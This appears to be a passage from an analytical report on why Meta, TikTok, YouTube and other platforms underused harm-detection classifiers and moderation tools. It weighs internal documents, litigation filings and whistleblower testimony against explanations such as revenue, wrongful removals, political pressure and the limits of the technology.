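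Penalties also make a high threshold for bans easier to defend. Suppose a penalty prevents half the harm a scammer would do, and does an honest advertiser a tenth of the harm a ban would. Replacing the penalty with a ban prevents the other half of the harm if the advertiser is a scammer, but adds nine-tenths of the harm of a wrongful ban if the advertiser is honest. A 95% threshold then implies that Meta treats a wrongful ban as about 11 times as harmful as a missed scammer, rather than the 19 times it would imply without penalties.

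This defence works only while Meta is unsure whether an advertiser is breaking its rules. In 2024, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It responded by charging the company more. Meta already knew about the violations when it raised the price, so a fear of banning an innocent business doesn't explain the decision. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the advertiser but didn't say when.

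### The China team

Meta earned more than $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, and its staff calculated that about 19% came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up an anti-fraud team for China, which cut the share to 9% during the second half of the year. Then, according to an internal document, the team was "asked to pause" because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, banned ads were back to about 16% of Chinese revenue.

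Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg didn't order its disbanding. He said Zuckerberg's instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including China. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had done or what the "pivot" was. Still, the figures show that Meta halved the problem within months, which counts against the explanation that it couldn't do better. They don't show how much AI contributed, because the team used a variety of enforcement tools.

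The recorded reasons for some related decisions were financial. Meta lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies to "unlock" revenue. It then found that half the ad revenue from newly verified agencies came from ads that broke its safety rules, and reimposed the freeze in late 2024.

The large Chinese agencies also had a special exemption. For most advertisers, Meta's systems often shut down flagged ads at once, but ads bought through these agencies stayed up until a person reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. In the review formula, D was large because the delay let scammers reach a huge audience. In May 2025, staff examined 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, and found that more than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague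 said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

This exchange is the most direct evidence in the series that revenue limited enforcement. By then Meta had its staff's findings as well as its models' predictions. The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month of the harmful ads, after checking that colleagues working on ad growth had no objection. Stone said these numbers weren't final and Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

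### Whether scams fell

Meta's main evidence of progress is a 58% fall in user reports of scam ads over 18 months. It also removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025, up to early November. The fall in reports reflects users' experience better than the number of removals does, but people may also stop reporting if they think nobody will respond. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but Platformer cites them as a reason to be cautious about any fall in reports.

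No platform publishes the share of ad views that go to scams, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Meta does worse than its rivals. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, about three times Meta's figure, but it also sells more advertising.

Rhode Island has sued Meta, alleging that it profits from scam ads and helps create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). In another case, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of preventing all exposure to misleading content (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*). No threshold can prevent all exposure, but this doesn't explain why Meta chose 95% instead of, say, 80%.

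European regulators have instead questioned whether Meta's detection was good enough. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission wrote that Meta had failed to put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still contest them.

### Self-harm and child-abuse classifiers

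The other main evidence about Meta's thresholds comes from a lawsuit over harm to students. In November 2025, lawyers for six American school districts set out their case against Meta and other platforms in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). They cite written answers that Meta gave under penalty of perjury about when its classifiers delete posts without human involvement.

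| Classifier | Score needed for automatic deletion | The districts' description |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury | 0.94 | Posts stay up even at 93.99% certainty |
| Eating disorders | No score is enough | Posts stay up even at "100% confidence" |
| Child sexual abuse material | No score is enough | Posts stay up even at "100% confidence" |
| Child sexualisation | No score is enough | Posts stay up even at "100% confidence" |

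Fear of wrongly deleting posts could explain the self-harm threshold. If the scores are calibrated and Meta can only delete a post or leave it up, a threshold of 0.94 means it treats a wrongful deletion as about 16 times as bad as a missed post. That seems high for material that might encourage a teenager to hurt themselves, but a wrongly deleted post might come from someone describing their recovery or asking for help. If Meta also demotes posts that score below 0.94 or sends them to reviewers, the true ratio would be lower.

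The amount of harmful material the threshold left up is less clear. According to an internal document, a "root cause" of the problem was that posts that broke the rules could score well below the threshold. The document also indicates that Meta found about three-quarters of self-harm posts reactively rather than by looking for them in advance.

The districts also call Meta's public statistics misleading, contrasting its estimate that at most 0.05% of content violated its self-harm policy with a 2021 survey in which 6.7% of respondents had been exposed to self-harm or suicide content in the previous week. The two figures could both be right, because the first is a share of content and the second is a share of respondents. If one post in 2,000 breaks the rules and such posts are spread evenly, a person who sees about 140 posts in a week has a 6.7% chance of seeing at least one. The survey also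 used the respondents' own judgement of what counted, not Meta's policy.

### What a score of 100% means

Fear of mistakes is a much weaker explanation for leaving a post up when the probability p that it breaks the rules is 100%. Deleting the post can't then be a false positive, so the expected cost of a mistaken deletion, (1 − p) × C_FP, is zero, however much the company dislikes such mistakes. A policy of leaving such posts up needs some other justification.

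The simplest possibility is that no post ever received a score of 100%. The districts infer from the absence of a threshold for automatic deletion that even a post with that score would not be deleted automatically. They don't cite a post that scored 100% and stayed up. *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm* (2025), a summary by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, presents this hypothetical case as something that happened, stating that Meta left content up "even when it determined with '100% confidence'" that the content broke its rules.

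A score of 1.00 also doesn't guarantee that a post breaks the rules. The score may be rounded, or come from a classifier that nobody has calibrated for material as rare as child abuse images. So Meta might have had good reason to distrust even the highest scores. But staff could have tested this by checking a sample of the top-scoring posts. If nearly all of them broke the rules, uncertainty would no longer be a reason to leave such posts up.

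Human review is a better defence, at least in principle. Meta's answers cover only automatic deletion by these classifiers, so the company may still have sent the flagged posts to reviewers, who then deleted them, or found known abuse images by other automatic means. If review was prompt, the lack of automatic deletion would have caused only a short delay.

But Meta didn't have enough reviewers. In November 2020, it had about 30% of the capacity it needed to review images of child exploitation, according to an internal document cited in the school districts' brief. When most items wait a long time or never reach a reviewer, the review formula implies that the platform should remove more posts automatically, because leaving a post in the queue is nearly the same as leaving it up.

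In 2021, Meta's product managers considered making it easier for child-safety classifiers to quarantine or delete posts automatically. They decided against it, citing a "high risk" of false positives, the harsh penalties for child-safety offences, and a lack of staff to handle appeals. These reasons are serious, because someone wrongly accused of sharing child abuse material could lose their account and have no practical way to get it back.

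The reasons are still incomplete, because deleting a post and punishing its author are separate steps. Meta could have hidden the highest-scoring posts immediately and withheld any penalty until a person had checked them. The author of a wrongly hidden post would then have lost some views instead of an account. As the districts point out, Meta could also have hired more appeals staff, so the shortage was partly a matter of money. Technical limits are hard to separate from unwillingness to pay, because spending less on appeals makes each false positive more harmful and so justifies a higher threshold.

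None of the recorded reasons involves engagement or advertising revenue. Meta's limits on account bans are similar. Instagram's former head of safety, Vaishnavi Jayakumar, testified that Meta suspended accounts for prostitution and sexual solicitation only at the 17th violation. An internal document described the area as "severely under-resourced". A very lenient limit can therefore result from a shortage of staff, and doesn't by itself show that the company is protecting revenue from the accounts.

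The litigation is unlikely to settle whether these thresholds were too high. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, a federal judge refused to end one district's case before trial, but this means only that there is enough of a dispute to try. The districts accept that US law lets Meta decide which posts to publish. They use the thresholds to argue that Meta misled the public when it claimed to remove such content and to have "zero tolerance" for sexual content involving minors. A jury could accept that argument without deciding what the right threshold would have been. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta defends its wider record, pointing to automatic restrictions on teenagers' accounts and controls for parents.

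The districts also describe a classifier that Meta never used. Instagram staff tried to build a model to identify posts likely to make people feel worse about their appearance, so the app could avoid recommending them to vulnerable teenagers. They estimated that such posts made up 57% of the recommendations in Explore for one in ten teenagers. A former employee testified that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, did not approve the project, and that the data scientist and data engineer who worked on it left the company. The team believed it had a solution, but the districts give neither the classifier's error rate nor Mosseri's reason for turning it down.

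## What current and former employees say

An experiment or a threshold can show how far a company used a model, but rarely why it went no further. Some employees know the reason because they heard a manager give it. Others infer it from the company's behavior, and they can be wrong about it even if they describe everything else accurately. Most of the employees who have spoken publicly worked at Meta, and several spoke as witnesses for people suing it.

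### Béjar on safety tools and growth

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015. He returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 and studied the well-being of teenagers on Instagram. In August 2026 he testified in a federal court in Oakland for four American states that accused Meta of designing its apps to hook young users. He told jurors that pay and performance reviews for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used the products and for how long, and that "in that context, safety was an afterthought" (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*).

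One of Béjar's examples was "Take a Break", a reminder that Instagram introduced in 2021. He called it "designed to fail", because people had to switch it on themselves and could dismiss it with a tap. SBS reported that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, admitted at the trial that Meta had not disclosed how few accounts used the reminder (1–2%). In December 2021, the day before Mosseri testified to Congress, Meta published a post in his name saying that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. Both figures can be true. If 2% of teenagers set the reminder and 90% of those keep it on, 1.8% of all teenagers have it on.

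Mosseri objected to the states' emphasis on the low numbers, according to the Associated Press (2026). He said use had since improved significantly and that Meta later turned its safety features on by default in Teen Accounts, the restricted accounts it launched in 2024.

The low numbers show that the reminder reached few people. Béjar's claim that it was "designed to fail" is stronger because it is about Meta's intent. He based it on the design and on his experience of building settings that few people turned on. In June the judge had cited internal documents to support the states' theory that Meta's time limits were a "public relations stunt", according to OPB's *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial about kids* (2026). The documents showed that employees knew more time on social media was bad for teenagers. But a company can know that and still build a weak tool just because it doesn't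 want to annoy people.

Béjar also described a detection system that Meta left unused. He testified that Meta had technology to flag potentially millions of suspected children under 13, its minimum age, but preferred "don't ask, don't tell" because this would increase profits in the longer term, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). In his own research he had found "tens of thousands" of children under 13 on Instagram, and he said Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for checking the ages of suspected children. He could observe those things, but the profit motive is his inference. Meta may also have had a legal motive, since US privacy law gives companies duties towards children they know to be under 13.

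Béjar thought Meta could do better. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he said of Zuckerberg. Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety and that he considered some of them well qualified. He also acknowledged that he had not worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period at the company and, as a contractor, had lacked access to some resources. His testimony is therefore stronger evidence of how Meta rewarded its staff than of why its leaders made particular decisions after 2019.

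Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told jurors that the company accepted a responsibility to act on teenagers' mental health. He conceded that some users struggle but argued research shows no clear link between teenagers' use of social media and lower well-being, according to The Next Web's *The young ones are the best ones*. A settlement then ended the trial early, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, so the jurors never gave a verdict on Béjar's account.

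### Boland, Simons and the revenue motive

Brian Boland, a former Meta vice president, helped build the company's advertising business and left after 11 years. "I really think they don't care," he said of user safety in a deposition excerpted by The Tech Oversight Project. In February 2026 he told jurors in Los Angeles that Zuckerberg and other leaders had consistently favoured growth and advertising revenue over safety, according to Daily Journal's *Former Meta vice president says growth trumped user safety* (2026).

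Boland knew first-hand how Meta makes money and how its executives spent their time. His account of what they cared about is his own judgement, which he introduced in the deposition as "my feeling". In the published extracts, he doesn't describe anyone rejecting a harm model. *The executive that helped build Meta's ad machine* reports that Zuckerberg had told the same jury a day earlier that Meta balances safety against free expression, not revenue. Boland's general impression isn't enough to establish which account is right.

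*Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* quotes the deposition of Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist who later became a British member of parliament. Simons said Facebook's ad system could infer from its data that a woman had just had a baby, and that it showed new mothers ads that might make them feel bad about their bodies, such as ads for cosmetic surgery. A colleague had worked on ways to change this but could not get them launched, he said, because people would click on fewer ads and Facebook would earn less.

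Simons described every element of the incentive argument, including a change to a model, a refusal and a financial reason. But he was recalling a conversation with someone else, and the published passage doesn't include a date, a test result or the name of the person who refused. He also testified that teams received bonuses for significantly increasing engagement, which supports what Béjar said about pay.

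Some of the evidence comes from messages employees wrote at the time, so it doesn't depend on memory. In one internal discussion, staff wrote that Meta's ranking was "literally just mathematically optimizing" for impressions and sessions, for teenagers as for everyone else. The same document includes the remark that optimising for sessions "just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers". These employees evidently believed that engagement and harm were connected. But they were describing the ranking system, and Meta's expert witnesses testified that moderation runs on separate programs. The messages don't show what happened when someone proposed giving those programs more influence.

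### Private accounts for teenagers

The school districts' evidence also includes an estimate by Meta's growth team of how many users Instagram would lose by making teenagers' accounts private by default. By 2020, the team had put the loss at 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year, according to The Tech Oversight Project. An employee wrote that the change was "likely to lead to a potentially untenable problem with engagement and growth", The Western Journal reported. The lawsuit alleges that Meta knew the change would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day.

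The estimate bears on premise 4, that managers decide by engagement or growth. It provides no evidence about whether Meta's classifiers were good enough, because private accounts are a design choice, not an AI tool. Meta also couldn't blame a delay on inaccurate technology, since a default setting doesn't have to predict anything.

Preventing 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day adds up to about 2 billion a year, or roughly 1,300 for each monthly user lost. According to another internal document, someone who joined Facebook at 13 had a lifetime value of about $350, more than for any older teenager. If Instagram's teenagers were worth as much, the yearly loss would be about $525 million (about 0.3% of Meta's 2024 revenue), or 27 cents for each unwanted interaction prevented.

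The Tech Oversight Project calls the estimate the underlying reason Meta didn't protect minors. The employee's warning makes that plausible, but the published extracts don't include a decision by Meta. Teen Accounts are now private by default, so Meta eventually either accepted the loss or came to expect a smaller one.

### Competing with TikTok

For its March 2026 documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*, the BBC spoke to more than a dozen insiders from Meta and TikTok. One was a former Meta engineer whom the BBC calls Tim. According to the BBC's article, republished by MyJoyOnline, his team had worked on reducing borderline content, including misogyny and conspiracy theories, until senior managers told it to allow more. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said. Meta was losing users' attention to TikTok, and he recalled people asking where they could find another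 2% or 3% of revenue for the next quarter.

Tim is the most direct of these witnesses on motive because he heard both the instruction and the reason for it. He was less sure who had made the decision, which he attributed to a senior vice president who, he believed, reported to Zuckerberg. If he is right, Meta switched off protection it already had in order to make money. But he is anonymous, and the article gives no date for the decision and no figures for how much more borderline content people saw.

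Matt Motyl, a senior researcher who ran ranking experiments at Meta between 2019 and 2023, spoke to the BBC under his own name and gave it internal documents. He said that Meta launched Reels, Instagram's answer to TikTok, in 2020 without sufficient safeguards. According to one document, bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in those on the main Instagram feed, hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement were 7% more prevalent. Better safeguards might not have closed these gaps, because Reels shows people many videos by strangers, who may attract ruder comments anyway.

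An internal presentation cited by the school districts is better evidence on how Meta built Reels. Staff counted more than 100 product launches in the first half of 2021, 17 of which led to "integrity regressions", meaning they made the product less safe. Most launches apparently did no measurable damage. But a witness testified that Meta didn't test how the launches affected one another, and that their combined effect later turned out to be harmful.

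Motyl also said that a safety proposal could fail without anyone at the top rejecting it, because safety staff needed the agreement of the teams in charge of Reels to launch a protective feature. Those teams had an incentive to refuse, he said, "because toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic". He was well placed to know the results of experiments, but he was inferring the other teams' motives.

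Another former senior employee said Meta put 700 people on Reels while turning down requests for two child-safety specialists and ten people to work on elections. Meta could presumably have afforded those 12 as well, though these figures leave out the safety staff it already had. Brandon Silverman, whose monitoring tool, CrowdTangle, Facebook bought in 2016, took part in some senior discussions in this period and described Zuckerberg as "very paranoid" about competition.

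Meta rejected the whistleblowers' claims. "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong," it told the BBC, adding that it had strict policies and had invested heavily in safety over the past decade. This doesn't quite address Tim's claim that Meta stopped limiting some content, which is different from deliberately amplifying it.

### How a rival changes the decision

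According to Tim, Meta's managers were worried about what a rival would gain. Their situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, each have a good harm model. If both use it fully, each earns 10. A company that holds its model back loses 2 because some advertisers leave and some users sue. If only one company holds back, its more gripping feed also takes users worth 4 from the other.

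| | Beta uses its model fully | Beta holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha uses its model fully** | Alpha 10, Beta 10 | Alpha 6, Beta 12 |
| **Alpha holds back** | Alpha 12, Beta 6 | Alpha 8, Beta 8 |

If Beta uses its model fully, Alpha earns 12 by holding back and 10 by using its own model fully. If Beta holds back, Alpha earns 8 by holding back too and 6 by using its model fully. Alpha therefore holds back whatever Beta does, and Beta does the same for the same reason. Each earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had used their models fully.

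In this game, a company holds back whenever the users it would win or keep are worth more (4) than holding back costs (2). If fines raised that cost to 5, a company facing a careful rival would earn 9 by holding back and 10 by using its model fully. Against a careless rival, it would earn 5 by holding back and 6 by using its model fully. Both companies would then use their models fully.

The competitive and basic forms of the argument have different implications for common rules. In the competitive form, Alpha and Beta would both welcome a rule that bound them equally, since it would raise their earnings from 8 to 10. But suppose cleaner feeds also lead people to spend less time on social media altogether, and this costs each company 3 if both use their models. Each would then earn 7 under the rule and 8 without it, so both would oppose it. A company facing that loss has a reason not to use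 its models fully even if it has no rivals.

Meta has asked for common rules on teenagers' use. "We cannot do it alone," it wrote to TikTok and YouTube in an open letter quoted by IAPP. About 30% of its August 2026 settlement depends on those two companies adopting similar limits, according to Fortune (2026). The competitive form predicts this, but any company that had just agreed to such limits would want its rivals to face them too. The limits also concern time and age checks, not harm models.

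It is uncertain how many users a company would lose by acting alone. In Kalra's experiment in India, the users most drawn to toxic posts reported spending more time on other platforms when they saw fewer such posts. Meta's internal documents describe the slower growth in teenage users after TikTok's American launch in 2018 as "an existential threat". Staff later wrote that Meta had closed much of the gap by 2022, after promoting Reels heavily. These documents show that young users will move to a more engaging app, but not that they moved because TikTok filtered less.

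Users could also move the other way. In the model by Banchio and colleagues, careful users may leave a harmful platform for a cleaner one. If enough users do this, a company gains from using its AI model fully even if its competitors don't, and the dilemma disappears.

### TikTok's employees

Ruofan Ding, a machine-learning engineer who worked on TikTok's recommendation system from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that his team paid little attention to what videos contained. "To us, all the content is just an ID," he said. He compared his team to people who build a car's engine and trust someone else to build the brakes. TikTok was improving its algorithm almost every week to gain market share, and he began to see more borderline videos, which appeared only after a person had browsed for a while.

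According to Ding, harm could increase simply because one team was improving engagement quickly while another was responsible for safety. He didn't describe managers refusing to use a harm model. A company can split engagement and safety between teams out of habit, but it may also have little reason to reorganise while engagement keeps rising.

A TikTok trust and safety employee, whom the BBC calls Nick, showed its reporters his team's internal dashboard several times during 2025. A complaint from a politician who had been compared to a chicken had a higher priority than complaints from two teenagers. One teenager, a 17-year-old in France, reported bullying and impersonation. The other, a 16-year-old in Iraq, said an account was sharing sexualised images that purported to be of her. Nick said that when his team asked to deal with young people's cases first, managers told it to keep to the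 existing order.

Nick saw the rankings and received the instruction, but he inferred that TikTok wanted a "strong relationship" with politicians so that they wouldn't regulate or ban it. If so, the motive was commercial but unrelated to engagement, and the threat of regulation made moderation worse for these teenagers. He also said that cuts, including the replacement of some moderators with AI, had limited TikTok's ability to deal with harmful material. In that respect, his complaint is that TikTok relies too much on AI.

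TikTok called the whistleblowers' claims "fabricated". It said that dedicated teams handle child-safety cases in parallel, so a case given low priority in Nick's queue may still have been handled quickly. The BBC's account doesn't establish how fast those teams dealt with the two teenagers' complaints.

A week after the documentary's release, TikTok's Alistair Law told British MPs that a safe environment was "a commercial imperative", because advertisers want to appear somewhere users trust. He said that in the third quarter of 2025 TikTok removed 99.3% of rule-breaking content before any user reported it, and 90% before anyone viewed it, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). These percentages can cover only videos that TikTok identified as breaking its rules, so they aren't evidence against Ding's point about borderline ones. But Law also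 said that TikTok stops recommending a video while fact-checkers assess it, and doesn't resume if they can't reach a conclusion, which means TikTok gives up some views on suspicion alone.

### YouTube's watch-time target

YouTube employees described pressure from an internal target of one billion hours of viewing a day, which managers set in 2012 and the company reached in October 2016. Bergen (2019) spoke to more than twenty current and recent staff for *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*, a Bloomberg investigation. Many said that leaders had failed to act on warnings for fear of reducing engagement.

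Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, had proposed a new category for videos that came close to breaking YouTube's rules. YouTube would keep them on the site but stop recommending them. The proposal went to the head of YouTube policy and was rejected. Zunger's published first-hand account gives no reason for the rejection.

After a conspiracy video about the Parkland school shooting reached YouTube's trending page in February 2018, policy staff suggested limiting the page's recommendations to vetted news sources. Management refused. The person who told Bergen about this didn't know why, but noted that YouTube was then trying to increase viewing time for news. It is again a guess, though a reasonable one, that management refused because of engagement.

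Engagement may not explain everything the article describes. In October 2017 YouTube's leaders proposed paying video makers according to how much engagement they attracted. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected the proposal partly because he feared it would push people further into material they already agreed with, according to two people familiar with the exchange. A third person said the concern was that payments would become too complicated. A former executive said lawyers had discouraged staff outside moderation from searching for bad videos, because knowing about them might weaken the company's legal position. Legal caution could explain some of the inaction that others blamed on watch time.

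YouTube denied that it put engagement above all else. It said that since 2017 its recommendations had used a measure of "responsibility" that included answers to satisfaction surveys, and that extreme content generally did not perform well. In January 2019, more than two years after Zunger left, it adopted his suggestion and stopped recommending borderline videos. By then the company had reached its watch-time goal and was facing heavy criticism from the press and politicians. The reversal shows that YouTube could accept the policy, but Bergen doesn't report how much viewing it lost as a result.

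### X and Snap

Comparable testimony about X and Snap is scarce. The school districts' brief has about 65 pages on Meta's conduct and 34 on Snap's, and X isn't a defendant. Settlements also kept some witnesses out of court. Snap and TikTok settled shortly before the Los Angeles trial at which Boland testified, according to Claims Journal (2026). In May 2026, Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled the first school district's case before trial, according to The Next Web's *Snap, YouTube, and TikTok settle school addiction lawsuit*.

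X's own statements are easier to find than those of its engineers. When one of the British MPs said that X was making money from misinformation, Wifredo Fernández, who works on government affairs for X, replied that it demonetises any post that receives a corrective note from its users. Later in the hearing, he agreed with Meta and TikTok that misinformation is bad for business. The same MP replied that X removes less of it than its rivals do, and must therefore think it good for business. Fernández denied this and said that X acts against manipulated media and against posts that could mislead people about how to vote. X's published ranking code doesn't show which safety changes its staff proposed or why managers turned any of them down.

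## Other reasons a platform may leave a model unused

Employees who saw a safety proposal fail often blamed engagement, sometimes without having heard a reason. Managers might have rejected the same proposal because they feared wrongful removals or a political fight, or because the model worked poorly or was expensive. They might also have thought that a company shouldn't decide what is good for society. Several of these motives can be present at once, so we can only tell them apart in cases where they would lead to different decisions.

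### Wrongful removals

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would use its filters less. The filters had scanned for every kind of violation, but would now focus on illegal content and severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Meta would act on less serious violations only after a user reported them. It would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed a post, he said in remarks quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. According to FIRE, an American free-speech group, Meta raised the threshold for demotions too.

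Meta said its systems were making too many mistakes. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been wrong. That implies at least 200,000 wrongful removals a day. EFF (2025), a digital rights organisation with no stake in Meta's revenue, agreed that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and mentioned reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content.

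By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the US. It switched off some error-prone systems, gave others more signals, raised thresholds and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. By the summer, the reduction exceeded 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, replied that a company makes fewer mistakes if it looks for fewer violations. Meta took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Some of the drop reflects looser rules on hateful speech. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and then cuts its removals by the same proportion, to about 460. If 10% of those are wrong, its mistakes fall by 69%, from 150 to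 about 46, but the share of correct removals rises only from 85% to 90%.

Meta has since published that share, which it calls precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports worldwide precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram for that quarter. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. Precision doesn't count the harmful posts a platform misses. Prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break the rules, is a better measure of those.

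Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of harm, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed this partly to its work on reducing mistakes, and gave the same reason for a further rise in the second quarter. By mid-2026 the figure was 0.20–0.21%. We can't attribute the whole increase to the January decision, because in late 2025 Meta changed how reviewers label its samples, and it attributed the 2026 rise to real-world events. Meta had also said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence.

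So Meta knowingly accepted some extra exposure to harm in return for fewer wrongful removals. A high threshold implies that the company gives wrongful removals a lot of weight, so this is what we would expect if its stated reason were true. But the engagement explanation also predicts that Meta would leave more posts up, and Meta hasn't published the effect on engagement.

Two details offer weak evidence about Meta's reasons. Meta kept proactively hiding bullying posts from teenagers, which means it had a usable bullying classifier and chose to rely on it less for adults. Greater concern for adults' speech or greater legal risk over teenagers could explain the difference. Meta also raised the threshold for demotions. Wrongful demotions do much less damage than wrongful removals, so fear of mistakes is a weaker reason to raise the threshold for demotions than for removals.

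### Political pressure

According to a former researcher quoted in journalist Karen Hao's *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021), Facebook's policy staff once blocked a model that detected medical misinformation because it affected conservatives more than liberals. The model had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The staff, who worked for Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of global policy, said the researchers couldn't launch it until it no longer affected conservatives more. The researcher saw no point in a model altered in that way.

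The dispute was about what makes a model fair. Facebook's Responsible AI team later wrote that if one side posts more misinformation, a fair model should flag more of that side's posts, while Kaplan's staff wanted the model to affect both sides equally. Suppose one group of users posts 300 false medical claims, another posts 10, and a detector catches 80% of each. It flags 240 posts from the first group and 8 from the second. If the platform has to flag equal numbers, it can flag only 8 from each group, and the total falls from 248 to 16.

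The policy staff's rule has some merit. A model learns from examples that people label, and if the labellers lean to one side, a large gap between the groups may reflect their bias. Requiring the model to affect the groups equally limits the damage without anyone having to settle who is right. But it also makes the model almost useless when one side really does post most of the falsehoods.

Hao relied on one anonymous source for the blocked model. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied that the team routinely interfered in this way and declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, said Hao's article mischaracterised how Facebook ranks content, according to *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, a summary in an AI newsletter.

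Nobody in this account gives engagement as the reason for blocking the model. Hao still treats the episode as part of Facebook's pursuit of growth, because angry conservatives might have left the platform or supported regulation. Under such a broad definition of growth, almost any political caution would count. The engagement explanation is narrower and concerns only how turning on the model affects people's use of the platform, so the policy team's objection was a separate reason.

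Hao's article also has evidence for the narrower explanation. Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the News Feed from 2016 to 2018, described how Facebook tested new models, including ones for catching posts that broke its rules. Engineers measured the effect on likes, comments and shares, and discarded a model if it reduced engagement too much. A moderation model may therefore have had to pass two tests, one for engagement and one for political balance.

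Politics is also a plausible reason for the January 2025 change. Kaplan, by then Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained it publicly less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme at the same time, and allowed some criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people that it had previously restricted. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* interpreted these changes as giving in to Trump. Engagement doesn't easily explain the timing, because harmful posts were presumably just as engaging in 2023. Worry about wrongful removals doesn't either, unless Meta had only just learned how many mistakes it was making.

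### What the models can do now

In 2021, a manager could reasonably have said that the technology wasn't good enough. Hao explained that a classifier trained to recognise Holocaust denial couldn't immediately spot denial of the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. Engineers had to collect thousands or even millions of examples of each new kind of post, and users could then evade the classifier by changing a few words.

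Some of Facebook's own researchers were sceptical too. One told Hao that a model meant to predict suicides during live video was "more of a PR stunt", because a few seconds of video contained too little information. Facebook disagreed and said the team had since identified people at risk. It also pointed out that AI had flagged about 95% of the hate speech Facebook removed in one quarter of 2020, though that percentage leaves out hate speech the company never found.

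Language models have removed much of the need for new examples, because a platform can write its rule in ordinary language and have the model apply it. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) covers this approach. Training still helps, however. In one experiment in that review, small models trained on Reddit comments had 11.5% higher accuracy on average than larger models without such training, and caught 25.7% more violations.

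*Case as Judge* (2026) tested a system that compares each new comment with past moderation decisions and classifies it by a vote among the most similar ones. On comments from three Reddit communities, it caught 90–92% of violations, and 87–90% of the comments it flagged were violations. On a platform where violations are much rarer, a far larger share of its flags would be wrong.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found this kind of difficulty when it tested GPT-5.1 and specialised classifiers on real tweets. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with stronger models. In every language studied, full automation would have removed a lot of harmless material or missed a substantial share of hate speech. But the specialised classifiers consistently ranked hateful tweets near the top, so human reviewers could find them quickly. In a simulation, about 1,000 reviewers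 were enough to greatly reduce exposure to hate in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many.

Meta's internal comparisons are more favourable. Meta (2026) announced in March that its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. A broader test of one system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, Meta also used language models to cut the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

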